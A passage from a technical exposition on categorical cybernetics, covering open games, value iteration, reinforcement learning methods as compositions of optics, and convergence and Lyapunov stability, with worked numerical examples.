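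- ε accepts x, given the function that varies x, keeps y fixed and returns the outcome for ε's agent;
- δ accepts y, given the function that varies y, keeps x fixed and returns the outcome for δ's agent.

If both relations are argmax, the accepted pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, since neither player can gain by changing their own move alone. In categories with random processes, two players could follow the same public coin toss, which would correlate their moves. The Nash product excludes all such correlated choices, because Capucci and colleagues want to model players who don't communicate.

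### One Prisoner's Dilemma, two kinds of agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With Alice's payoff first, the payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each decision is a parametrised optic that takes a move from its parameter port, sends it to the right, and passes the resulting payoff back through the same port. The arena is the game without the agents' goals. Here it consists of the two decisions side by side, followed by the payoff costate. It takes a pair of moves through its parameter port and returns a pair of payoffs, so it is the same function as the payoff table.

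If we now attach two separate maximisers, argmax ⊠ argmax, they rule out (cooperate, cooperate) because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. They also rule out the outcomes where only one player defects, because the other could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. They accept (defect, defect) because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1.

To model one agent who makes both decisions, we attach an optic to the parameter port. Its forward map passes on both moves, and its backward map adds the two payoffs. The totals are 6 if both moves are cooperative, 5 if only one is, and 2 if neither is. A single argmax on top therefore accepts only (cooperate, cooperate). We get the same result if we use the optic to turn argmax into a selection relation on pairs of moves instead of using it to change the arena's payoffs.

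The two attachments accept entirely different outcomes in the same arena, but the single agent's result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the highest total would be 7, and the single agent would accept only the two outcomes in which exactly one move is cooperative. The separate maximisers would still accept only (defect, defect).

Two agents can behave differently from one even when their interests are identical. Suppose two people are carrying a sofa and each heads for the left or the right door. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and 0 if they choose different doors. Two maximisers accept (left, left) as well as (right, right), because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent accepts only (right, right), because it can change both moves at once. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues make the same point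 with two players in a game tree who always receive equal payoffs but still can't coordinate a change of strategy.

They introduced this version of open games because earlier versions had no explicit notion of a player, and they prove that it reproduces the equilibria of ordinary game trees. But they warn of the "highly non-compositional nature of selection functions". Most operations for building arenas do not extend correctly to the selection functions attached to those arenas. They therefore recommend building the arena first and choosing the selection functions afterwards, which limits how much of a game one can assemble from independent parts.

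### Running the loop or looking for a resting point

Gradient descent closes the loop by computing a new parameter and running the system again. A selection relation closes it by specifying which choices would satisfy the agents, but not how the agents would reach them. We can also describe a learner with a selection relation that selects a parameter if the gradient there is zero, so that another update would leave it unchanged.

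For the model wx + b with the single example above, every pair (w, b) with 3w + b = 5 satisfies the equilibrium condition, and these pairs form a line. Gradient descent from (2, 1) with α = 0.05 halves the error at each step and approaches one point on that line, (1.4, 0.8). In this case, the equilibrium condition gives all the possible resting points, and the iteration shows which one the system approaches from a given start.

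Sometimes the iteration never reaches an equilibrium. Suppose the sofa carriers start with (left, right) and each keeps switching to the best reply to the other's last move. They alternate between (right, left) and (left, right) forever, although both (left, left) and (right, right) are equilibria.

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* describes repeated training by treating each step as a map from parameters to parameters, itself parametrised by a training example. Composing these maps in Para collects the examples, just as composing layers collects weights. For example, suppose the parameters start at (2, 1) and we train first on the input 3 with answer 5, then on the input 1 with answer 4. The parameters become (1.7, 0.9) and then (1.77, 0.97). Training on the same examples in the opposite order gives (1.72, 0.94), so the path of the weights depends on the order of the examples as well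 as on the examples themselves.

### Iterating an optic

This description covers training steps that someone has already assembled. Hedges gives a more general construction for connecting a backward pass directly to the next forward pass in *Iteration with Optics*, a post for the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics. He writes that almost every application outside game theory needs iteration, and that the programme had been handling it "only semi-formally".

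His iteration data for a pair (X, X′) consist of

- a memory M;
- an initial state, from I to M ⊗ X;
- an iterator, from M ⊗ X′ to M ⊗ X.

The initial state supplies the first value of X. A costate k then returns a response in X′. The iterator turns this response into the next value of X and updates the memory. Repeating this gives an infinite stream of values.

If we attach the gradient-descent lens to the model, the port accepts a parameter and returns a new one. The iterator can then pass the new parameter on unchanged and needs no memory. Starting from (2, 1), the stream continues with (1.7, 0.9), (1.55, 0.85) and (1.475, 0.825).

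We can also cut the loop between the model and the optimiser. The model now returns a gradient g, and the iterator has to compute p − αg, so its memory must contain the current parameter p. Hedges states that the memory can be eliminated whenever the category is cartesian, leaving only an initial value and a map from X′ to X. This can't be right in general, because the same gradient must lead to different new parameters at different steps. The short Haskell program in the post has this problem because it always subtracts from the initial parameter. Its second step would give w = 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.85 instead of 1.55. Hedges's general definition, which keeps the memory, gives the correct value.

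The construction then attaches iteration data to the parameter port, as the founding paper does with selection relations. In a control loop, the wire that leaves the backward pass bends round and becomes an input to the next forward pass. Hedges bends this wire upwards, treats its value as a parameter, and cuts the loop there. Cutting the loop at a different place gives a system that counts as the same. Closing the loop with selection relations and closing it with iteration data therefore have the same form, a parametrised optic with extra data on its port. Hedges sees this as part of a pattern in which the field has "only two ideas", optics and parametrisation, and keeps combining them.

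St. Clere Smithe starts from games instead and defines a cybernetic system as a generalised open game together with a dynamical system that realises it, subject to a coherence condition.

### Feedback inside the system

In the founding paper, a player's reasoning takes place outside the game. The arena produces a function from moves to payoffs, and the selection relation is then applied to that function. The paper's diagrams show selection functions as boxes on top of the arena, but according to a footnote, this part of the drawing is informal. Capucci later said that "open games with agency" have no agents. Agents were supposed to be systems plugged into the parameter port, as gradient descent is, but a selection relation is only a label on that port.

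He calls his alternative "diegetic", a term from the study of narrative for what exists inside the world of a story, such as dialogue but not a voice-over. The main change is to send back an entire payoff function instead of a single payoff. If f goes from X to Y, its backward map takes a payoff function u on Y and returns u∘f, a payoff function on X. Like backpropagation, this works backward through the game, turning a function that gives the payoff for each final outcome into one that gives the payoff for each earlier move.

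A component that Capucci calls the Nashator then splits the joint payoff function between the players. It gives each player the part that describes changes to their own move, with the other's current move fixed. A selection lens passes the player's strategy forwards and turns the payoff function that comes back into a set of best replies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, writing C for cooperate and D for defect, this gives:

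| Current moves (Alice, Bob) | Alice's payoff from C or D | Bob's payoff from C or D | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | (D, D) |
| (C, D) | 0 or 1 | 3 or 5 | (D, D) |
| (D, C) | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | (D, D) |
| (D, D) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | (D, D) |

Only (D, D) is a best reply to itself. Capucci proves that, for any game in this form, the Nash equilibria are exactly the strategies that appear among their own best replies. An equilibrium is thus a resting point of a system that one could also run. Since there may be several best replies, running the system also requires a rule for choosing which to try next.

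In the comparison with learning, payoff functions correspond to gradients, u∘f to the reverse derivative, and the selection function to the map that turns a gradient into a direction of movement. An important difference is that splitting feedback between players can lose information, whereas the partial derivatives with respect to two parameters together give the whole gradient. The two payoff functions that Alice and Bob receive at (D, D) contain only the numbers 0 and 1, so even combined they don't show that both players could get 3 if both changed their moves.

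Without the Nashator, the players receive the joint function and form a coalition. Capucci points out that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but no standard way to form one, since the members have to agree on how to divide the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we made that decision for the single agent by adding the payoffs. If we had given all the weight to Alice's payoff, the agent would have chosen (D, C).

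One could object that a costate that always sends back the same payoff function ignores what the players actually did. Capucci prefers a version that subtracts the actual payoff from every entry. At (C, C), Alice would then receive 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Game theorists call this difference regret. Subtracting the actual payoff leaves the best replies unchanged, but makes the feedback more like a derivative, since it describes changes from the current point.

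One drawback of sending back whole functions is their size. Ten players with two moves each have 1,024 possible outcomes, and the joint function lists ten payoffs for each outcome. Another is that, in the simple version of the theory, every part of the game has to use the same set of payoffs, and every player can see everyone else's. Capucci concedes that this "defeats the point of compositionality" and suggests a more elaborate version that allows the set of payoffs to vary.

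### Who supplies the goal?

In all these constructions, the modeller supplies the goal by choosing the loss, the payoffs, the selection relation or the sign, and the consequences follow mathematically. The diegetic version moves the player's reasoning into the system, but the selection lens still needs a selection function from outside. One might object that a theory of goal-directed systems should explain where goals come from.

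Capucci and colleagues could reply that they separate the goal from the rest on purpose. Their version of game theory distinguishes a decision from the goal of maximising its payoff and from the mechanism the agent uses to pursue that goal, whereas earlier open games combined decisions and agents. This separation lets us keep the Prisoner's Dilemma fixed and change only who is choosing and what they want. Someone designing an auction or a training procedure needs to ask what happens under such changes.

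The reply works well when the goal is known or when the designer gets to choose it. It is less helpful when we meet an unfamiliar system and want to know what its goal is. A player who defects might be maximising her payoff, or she might have a selection relation that accepts defection whatever the payoffs are. We could test this by changing the payoffs so that cooperation is better for her. But the theory only predicts what each kind of player would do in the new game, and inferring the goal from the results requires further assumptions about which goals are plausible. (Whether a supplied goal is enough to make something an agent is a further question.)

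The same division of labour appears in the programme's plans for AI. *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, another post by the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, proposes neural network architectures that would act to bring about or avoid certain states of the world no matter what they learn. Its author offers a way to connect such preferences to the architecture, but leaves others to decide which states are good.

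## Value iteration and reinforcement learning as composition of optics

In planning problems such as the household's savings plan, the modeller expresses the goal as a reward for each step. But a good step may bring its reward only much later. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto showed in 2022 that value iteration, a standard way of estimating long-run reward, is a composition of optics.

### Markov decision processes

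The usual model of these problems is a Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set Act of actions, and two functions. The transition f(s, a) gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and u(s, a) is the immediate reward. "Markov" means that neither function depends on earlier states or actions. A policy π chooses an action π(s) for each state s.

The value V(s) of a policy is the total of all future rewards from s, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by βᵏ. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Everything after the first reward adds up to β times the value of the next state, which gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

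V(s) = u(s, π(s)) + βV(f(s, π(s)))

In a two-state example with discount factor β = 0.9, state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, and state B gives no reward and leads to A. Then V(A) = 1 + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 0.9V(A), so V(A) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and V(B) ≈ 4.74.

Two equations are easy to solve, but a realistic problem may have millions of states. Policy evaluation instead starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats this with each new estimate. Starting from zero, the estimates are:

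| Updates | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.9 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 4.74 |

After three updates, V(A) is the discounted total of the first three rewards, 1 + 0 + 0.81. An update, which Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call "value improvement", improves the estimate without improving the policy. If we start from the guess (10, 10), the first update lowers it to (10, 9).

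### The Bellman optic

A value function takes a state and returns a number, so it is a costate of (S, ℝ). The decision process itself gives an optic from (S × Act, ℝ) to (S, ℝ), with

- forward map: (s, a) ↦ f(s, a), saving s and a in memory;
- backward map: (s, a, v) ↦ u(s, a) + βv.

A policy π gives an optic from (S, ℝ) to (S × Act, ℝ). Its forward map sends s to (s, π(s)), and its backward map returns the number it receives unchanged. Putting the policy's optic before the decision process's gives an optic from (S, ℝ) to itself, which we can call the Bellman optic of π.

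Placing this optic in front of a value function gives another costate, which is the updated value function. Suppose the current estimate is (1, 0.9) and we start in A. The forward map outputs B, the costate returns 0.9, and the backward map turns this into 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, which is the third update in the table.

Repeated policy evaluation is therefore a chain of copies of one optic that ends in the initial guess. Since composition is associative, we can compose the copies before choosing a guess. Composing three copies gives an optic that sends A to B, turning the response v into 1.81 + 0.729v, and sends B to A, turning v into 0.9 + 0.729v. Applying it to the initial guess (0, 0) gives (1.81, 0.9), and applying it again gives about (2.47, 2.22), the result of six single updates.

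Textbooks describe an update as a function from value functions to value functions, and such functions also compose. Rodríguez Sakamoto calls the optic a refinement of this view. A function between value functions could use the estimates for all states at once. In the deterministic case, an optic can use only the estimate for the state that its forward map outputs, so the claim that policy evaluation comes from an optic rules out updates that need any other estimate.

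Transitions are often random. If the agent's attempt to leave B fails half the time, the estimate (1, 0) gives B a new value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto model random transitions with mixed optics. The forward map is a random process, while the backward map belongs to a category whose objects allow averaging and whose arrows preserve averages. The map v ↦ u + βv qualifies because averaging before applying it gives the same result as averaging afterwards. Hedges had planned to publish the idea earlier, but he and Rodríguez Sakamoto recall that it was "quite uninteresting" before researchers learned to model random transitions with optics.

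The savings plan shows how awkward the choice of category can be. With normally distributed income, the natural category contains linear functions with added constants and normally distributed noise. A rule that stops the bank balance at zero is not linear, so Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto let the balance become negative. They can still stop the household from spending more than it has, but only by imposing that limit during the search for the best action, which takes place outside the category.

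### Where the maximum enters

So far, the agent in the two-state example has had no choice. Now let it either go to B for a reward of 1, as before, or stay in A for a reward of 0.2. (In B, both actions lead to A and pay nothing, since the definition gives every state the same actions.)

If the agent always stays, V(A) = 0.2 + 0.9V(A), so V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Policy improvement compares the actions using these values. Staying is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2, while going once and then following the old policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62, so the new policy is to go. Evaluating the new policy gives V(A) of about 5.26. Staying once and then following the new policy would be worth only about 4.94, so the agent has no reason to change again.

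This procedure, in which the agent evaluates a policy fully before improving it, is policy iteration. Value iteration improves the policy at every update:

| Estimate for (A, B) | Going | Staying | Choice in A | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | Go | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.1 | Stay | (1.1, 0.9) |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 1.81 | 1.19 | Go | (1.81, 0.99) |

The second choice is wrong in the long run because the estimate does not yet include the reward that follows a return from B. The third update corrects it. With a finite number of states, both procedures eventually reach the best policy.

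Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto illustrate the difference between policy evaluation and value iteration on a grid of 16 squares, where the agent moves up, down, left or right and only the top-left corner has a reward. Their numbers depend on the run ending there. If the agent starts with the policy "always go up", three rounds of policy evaluation give positive values to the four squares in the left-hand column. Three rounds of value iteration give positive values to ten squares, because the agent can also choose to go left.

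Value iteration is still a chain of optics, but the optic can change from one update to the next. In the two-state example, the chain contains the optics for going, staying and going again, in that order. Each update composes an optic with a costate, but choosing the optic requires comparing the two actions under the current estimate, and this comparison happens outside the composition. Players in classical games likewise maximise outside the arena.

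No single lens performs the whole update. The new value of A is the larger of 1 + 0.9V(B) and 0.2 + 0.9V(A), so it depends on the estimates at both states, but a lens would have to send A to one particular state and use only the estimate there.

- If it sent A to B, changing the estimate from (0, 0) to (1, 0) could not affect the result. But the correct result rises from 1 to 1.1.
- If it sent A to A, changing the estimate from (0, 0) to (0, 1) could not affect the result. But the correct result rises from 1 to 1.9.

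The choice of action has the same problem, since it also depends on both estimates. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto admitted in 2024 that their first paper was ambiguous about whether policy improvement comes from an optic, and said that it does not. Rodríguez Sakamoto later stated this as a proposition, with a string-diagram proof.

A random transition and a maximum over actions both make the new value depend on several states. For a random transition, the forward map outputs one state at random and the backward map preserves the average. A maximum requires comparing runs that start with different actions, but one run of the optic contains only one of those actions.

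### Learning from samples

A reinforcement learner does not know the transitions and rewards that policy evaluation and improvement require. It usually keeps a table of action values, in which Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Under the policy of always staying, Q(A, stay) is 2 and Q(A, go) is 2.62. The agent can compare these entries directly, whereas comparing actions from V alone would require predicting the next state and the reward.

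If the agent knew the transitions, the same two optics would also update action values when composed in the opposite order, with the decision process first and the policy second. But Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto conceded in 2022 that Q-learning, a widely used method for learning action values from experience, does not make essential use of optics. Their 2024 construction addresses this in three steps.

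**A lens for each sample.** The simplest case is a method called SARSA. Its name comes from the sample it uses, which consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The sample is the parameter of a lens with

- forward map: send out (s′, a′);
- backward map: receive a number v and return (s, a, r + βv).

Suppose the table contains Q(B, go) = 1, Q(A, go) = 3 and Q(A, stay) = 1. The agent goes from B to A, receives no reward, and then explores by staying. The lens sends out (A, stay), the table returns 1, and the backward map returns 0.9 as the target for Q(B, go).

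A table of action values is a costate, so placing the lens in front of it gives a result that depends only on the sample and the table. This step applies a functor K, which turns an optic into a function between costates. K is contravariant, meaning that it reverses direction, so an optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) becomes a function from costates of (Y, Y′) to costates of (X, X′). For SARSA, applying K gives a function G that takes a sample and a table Q and returns the target r + βQ(s′, a′), labelled with the entry (s, a) it belongs to.

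G becomes the backward map of a second optic, which Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the model. The model's forward map turns the table into a policy, such as usually choosing the action with the highest entry but sometimes choosing at random. This policy enters the agent, a parametrised optic, through its parameter port. The agent receives a state from the environment, sends out an action and receives feedback, from which it makes a sample. The sample returns through the same port to the model, where G uses it to compute a target.

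A starting table and an update rule close the loop at the other end of the model, as in Hedges's general construction for iterating optics. The usual rule replaces the entry Q(s, a) with (1 − α)Q(s, a) + αG, where α is a learning rate and G is the target. With α = 0.5, Q(B, go) changes from 1 to 0.95. Parametrised optics appear at two levels because the first lens supplies the backward map of the second.

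The update rule has to be separate because it uses two entries of the table, the old Q(s, a) and the next Q(s′, a′), and a lens can use only one. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto solve this by having the first lens return what they describe as a change to the table, similar to a gradient, but for SARSA it returns a target. In the example, the target is 0.9 and the change from the old entry is −0.1. A target is closer to the requests that learners send in the construction of Fong and colleagues than to the gradients that replaced those requests.

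### Four families of methods

The main families of reinforcement learning methods differ in how they compute the target. Suppose the run that began in B continues. The agent stays in A for 0.2, then goes to B for 1, and the run ends. With the same table as before, the targets for Q(B, go) are:

| Method | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 0 + 0.9 × 3 | 2.7 |
| Monte Carlo | 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 | 0.99 |
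| SARSA | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Q-learning | 0 + 0.9 × 3 | 2.7 |

Dynamic programming includes policy iteration, value iteration and similar methods. It uses known transitions and rewards, so the model needs no sample from the agent and can update every table entry at once. A Monte Carlo method uses the rewards from a complete run. The table still determines the policy in the forward map, but the backward map does not use it. Temporal-difference methods, such as SARSA and Q-learning, combine observed rewards with estimates from the table. Here the transition is not random, so Q-learning has the same target as dynamic programming, but the agent learns the transition by making it.

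SARSA and Q-learning differ in where the second action comes from. SARSA uses the action the agent took, which was to stay. In its diagram, the model sends one policy to two copies of the agent, one for each action. Q-learning uses the action with the highest entry, even though the agent did something else, and in its diagram the second action comes from a separate policy inside the model. The diagrams show why researchers call SARSA "on-policy" and Q-learning "off-policy".

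Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. A deep Q-network uses weights θ to estimate Q(s, a), and its loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the target. For a table, a gradient step of size α/2 on this loss is the same as the usual update rule. With Q = 1, a target of 0.9 and α = 0.5, the derivative is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, so the step gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95, as the update rule does. Optimisers such as Adam can therefore replace the update rule when θ replaces the table.

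But this derivative treats the target as a constant, although the target also depends on the estimates. Suppose the agent always stays in A and the current estimate is 0. The target is 0.2 + 0.9Q, so the loss is (Q − 0.2 − 0.9Q)². Treating the target as constant gives a derivative of −0.4, and the estimate rises to 0.1. Differentiating the whole expression gives −0.04, and the estimate rises only to 0.01. Supervised learning also discards the correction to the target, but there the target does not depend on the weights. A functor that differentiates the whole calculation would produce a different learning rule, so the modeller has to specify where the derivative stops.

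Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. Since only the actor affects the environment, the critic appears only in the backward half of the model. The published formula for updating the critic is incomplete because it gives only the number r + βV(s′) − V(s). Updating a critic with many weights also requires the gradient of V(s), which determines how that number changes each weight.

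The construction also covers several kinds of environment. In offline learning, the environment ignores the agent's action and supplies recorded experience. In a bandit problem, an action earns a reward but doesn't affect the next state, so the diagram omits the wire for that effect. If only one action is possible, the problem becomes one of prediction.

### How much the coverage proves

In the thesis, Rodríguez Sakamoto repeats the claim that this coverage is strong evidence that the approach is natural. The evidence is stronger for the first level of the construction than for the second.

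At the first level, optics separate updates that use one estimate from updates that compare several. SARSA gives a lens because its target uses only Q(s′, a′). Q-learning's target uses the largest of the entries for s′, so by the earlier argument it does not give a lens. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto note that their lens representation works only for methods that use the value function once. After working through SARSA, they treat G simply as a function. The first two steps of the construction therefore contribute nothing to the account of Q-learning, which begins with the third.

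At the second level, almost any method fits, because any two functions of the right types make a lens. A rule that ignores every reward and always returns a target of 0 would fit as well as SARSA does, although the agent would learn nothing from it. The 2024 paper has no general definition of a Bellman operator and gives SARSA as a "definition by example". Rodríguez Sakamoto's thesis defines sample-based operators as functions that take a sample and a table and return a direction in which to change the table. The definition starts from an ordinary Bellman operator but doesn't require the new function to approximate it, so the rule that always returns 0 still qualifies.

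The diagrams for SARSA and Q-learning are better evidence of naturalness than the number of methods covered, because they express an established distinction as a difference in wiring. However, the people who drew them already knew the distinction. A condition on the wiring or on G that excluded the useless rule and kept the methods that work would be much stronger evidence. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto do not supply such a condition, because they set convergence aside in the 2024 construction.

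## Convergence, stability and speed: what the diagrams leave out

Whether a learning rule converges often depends on numbers that make no difference to the shape of its optic. Take gradient descent on the loss ½x². The gradient is x, so a step with learning rate α changes x to (1 − α)x. Starting from x = 1, four learning rates give:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | First values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
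| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | Slow convergence |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Fast convergence |
| 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Endless alternation |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Divergence |

Bringing x below 0.01 takes 7 steps with a rate of 0.5 and 459 steps with a rate of 0.01. All four rules are well-formed optics with the same types and wiring, and the theorems about composition apply equally to all of them.

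Coupling causes a worse problem. Suppose two systems each halve their state at every step, so that either would settle at zero by itself. Now let each also add c times the other's state:

- new x = 0.5x + cy
- new y = 0.5y + cx

With c = 1, the pair goes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) and then to (2.25, 2.25). Each step multiplies the sum of the states by 0.5 + c = 1.5 and their difference by 0.5 − c = −0.5. These factors are the eigenvalues of the pair, and one eigenvalue larger than 1 in size is enough to make the pair blow up. The pair settles only if c lies between −0.5 and 0.5. As with the average temperatures in the kitchen, we can't work out whether the whole is stable from whether each part is. The same difficulty arises in adversarial networks, where each network's gradient depends on the other's weights.

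### What control theory adds

Control engineers deal with coupling by recording more about each system than whether it is stable. For example, they record its gain, the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. A constant input of 1 makes the state of a halving system settle at 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, which matches its gain of 2. A signal that travels once round the coupled pair passes through both systems and both couplings, which together amplify it by at most 2c × 2c = 4c². The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if this product is below 1, so c has to be less than 0.5 in size. That is the exact limit in this case, but the test is often too cautious because it ignores signs. If one system adds 0.7 times the other's state and the other subtracts 0.7 times the first's, the pair fails the test with a product of 1.96, but it is still stable because each step multiplies its distance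 from zero by about 0.86.

Another tool is contraction. A map is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most some constant k below 1. Under mild conditions, repeating it leads to a single fixed point from any start, and k bounds the speed. Contractions applied in sequence form another contraction, so factors of 0.5 and 0.8 give a factor of at most 0.4. But wiring diagrams also copy signals and add them. Copying x and adding the copies gives 2x, which doubles every distance, so copying or addition must increase some distances, however we measure the distance between pairs. A diagram whose boxes are all contractions can therefore describe a system that isn't a contraction.

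A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. For gradient descent on ½x², we can try x². A step with α = 0.5 cuts x² to a quarter of its value, while a step with α = 2.5 multiplies it by 2.25. If the systems in the coupled pair ran separately, x² and y² would each fall to a quarter. With c = 1, however, one step from (1, 1) raises x² + y² from 2 to 4.5.

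Anyone who knows the maps inside an optic can try to calculate these quantities. But the definition of an optic doesn't include them, and composing two optics doesn't combine the quantities for each. Several researchers have tried to add the missing structure.

### Distances between optics

The usual proof that value iteration converges relies on contraction. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, one update of policy evaluation turns the guesses (0, 0) and (10, 10) into (1, 0) and (10, 9). The largest difference between the two guesses at any state falls from 10 to 9, and it falls below 0.1 after 44 updates. With a discount factor of 0.99, that would take 459 updates. The proof also uses the fact that an update preserves any inequality between value functions that holds at every state. Contraction implies that the updates converge to a single value function, and the proof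 uses the preserved ordering to show that this function is optimal.

Since the Bellman optic produces each update by composition, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto ask whether the category of optics could be enriched in ordered metric spaces. Optics of the same type would then have an order and a distance between them, and composition would never increase distances or reverse the order. They don't know whether such an enrichment exists.

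A backward map that doubles its response also doubles the difference between two value functions, so the enriched category would have to exclude such optics or measure them differently. The enrichment also wouldn't supply the factor of 0.9, because every category contains identity arrows, which leave distances unchanged. The general condition can therefore only ensure that distances don't grow.

The forward maps also make it harder to define a distance between optics. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest measuring either the backward maps alone or both maps. Suppose two optics multiply the response by 0.9, but one sends state A to itself and the other sends it to B. If we measure only the backward maps, the distance between these optics is 0. But if we compose each with a value function that gives 0 to A and 10 to B, the results at A are 0 and 9, so ignoring the forward maps can't work for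 arbitrary value functions. To measure both maps, they suggest the Kantorovich metric, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This requires a distance between states, and value functions that don't change too steeply from one state to the next.

Metric coinduction doesn't need a distance between optics. Feys and colleagues, whose work Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto hope to connect with their own, apply this method to decision processes. If some value function has a property, and both updates and limits preserve the property, then the fixed point has it too. In the example, a value function with no entry above 10 still has none after an update, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. So we know the true values can't exceed 10 without calculating them (the larger is about 5.26). But one first has to prove contraction for the whole process, because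 the method doesn't derive it from the parts.

Continuous time is a separate difficulty, because composing two optics in the value-iteration paper means taking one step after another, and continuous time has no next step. Open games have the same limitation, so they can't describe a game in which one player continuously chases another. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest assigning an arrow to every interval of time and requiring the arrows for adjoining intervals to compose to the arrow for the combined interval. For the equation dx/dt = −x, an interval of length t multiplies x by e⁻ᵗ, so intervals of 1 and 2 give e⁻¹ × e⁻² = e⁻³, the same as an interval of 3. Gradient descent on ½x² doesn't meet this requirement, because two steps of 0.5 multiply x by 0.25, while one step of 1 multiplies it by 0. The continuous equation converges from every starting point, so the divergence at α = 2.5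 comes entirely from taking large discrete steps.

### Lyapunov's theorem in a category

In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) add the missing structure as axioms. They start with a category that has products, an object E of states, an object T of times that can be added, and an object R of measurements with an order and a zero. They also assume a distance map from E × E to R that is zero only between equal points. A flow φ takes a time t and a state x to the later state φ(t, x).

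Write |x| for the distance from x to an equilibrium, a state that the flow never moves. The equilibrium is stable if |φ(t, x)| ≤ h(|x|) at all times, where h is an increasing, invertible function with h(0) = 0. A Lyapunov morphism is an arrow V from E to R that satisfies

- a(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ b(|x|), for two functions a and b of the same kind as h;
- V(φ(t, x)) ≤ V(x).

The theorem is that an equilibrium with a Lyapunov morphism is stable. The proof needs only one chain of inequalities:

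a(|φ(t, x)|) ≤ V(φ(t, x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ b(|x|)

Undoing a on both sides gives the required bound. The converse also holds if R has suitable least upper bounds, because we can then define V(x) as the greatest distance that the run from x reaches.

Moeller (2026), in *Hybrid systems as coalgebras*, illustrates the classical theorem with the equations dx/dt = −0.5x − 3y and dy/dt = x − 0.5y. A solution starting at (1, −1) at first moves away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). But V = x² + 3y² always falls along it, since the rate of change of V is −V. V starts at 4, and x² + y² is never more than V, so the solution stays within a distance of 2 of the equilibrium.

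The main practical attraction of Lyapunov's method is that it can show a system is stable without solving its equations. Moeller (2024), in a Category Theory Zulip thread, gives the example of a walking robot that must repeatedly check that it won't fall over. The theorem for flows lacks this advantage because a flow is already a solution. *Categorical Lyapunov Stability II* (Ames, Mattenet and Moeller, 2025) therefore describes a system by its local rule. The rule is a coalgebra, a map from the states E to F(E), where the functor F determines what a rule has to specify. In discrete time, F(E) is E, and the rule gives the next state. For differential equations, the rule gives a velocity at each state.

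The theorem also relies on an axiom that connects the local rule with the long run. Roughly, if a measurement never rises at any moment, it never exceeds its starting value. This follows by induction in discrete time and by calculus in continuous time. The theorem covers the rest of the argument for every setting, but someone must still prove the axiom for each new one. In the Zulip thread, Capucci similarly wondered whether a very general version of Lyapunov's idea merely moves the "meat" of the problem into defining the right setting.

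The theory isn't about optics, but it applies to the map from states to states that results from closing an optic's loop. It distinguishes the two learning rates, since x² is a Lyapunov function for α = 0.5 and no Lyapunov function exists for α = 2.5. This is possible only because the theory's categories contain unstable systems. If every arrow had to preserve or reduce distances, every equilibrium would automatically be stable. Ames and colleagues found this requirement too restrictive and also allow Lipschitz maps, which can increase distances by up to a constant factor.

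Stability is weaker than convergence. With α = 2 the equilibrium is stable, because x never moves further away than where it started, but x alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Moeller wrote in June 2025 that he and his co-authors were preparing a separate paper on systems that approach their equilibrium. He also said their definitions allow only deterministic behaviour, possibly because they assume a cartesian category. The theory therefore doesn't cover random processes, which optics can model.

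The theorem also doesn't help find V, which is often the hard part. According to a report the mathematician John Baez quoted in the thread, an AI system from Meta found Lyapunov functions for 10.1 percent of the polynomial systems it was given, compared with 2.1 percent for traditional methods. A coupled pair needs a V that covers both parts, and adding the parts' own functions may not give one.

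### Energy as part of the system

In *Organizing Physics with Open Energy-Driven Systems*, Capucci, Lynch and Spivak (2024) work in continuous time. The components run at once, and composition connects them instead of putting one after another. Each system has an energy and a "reaction" that turns the energy's gradient into a velocity.

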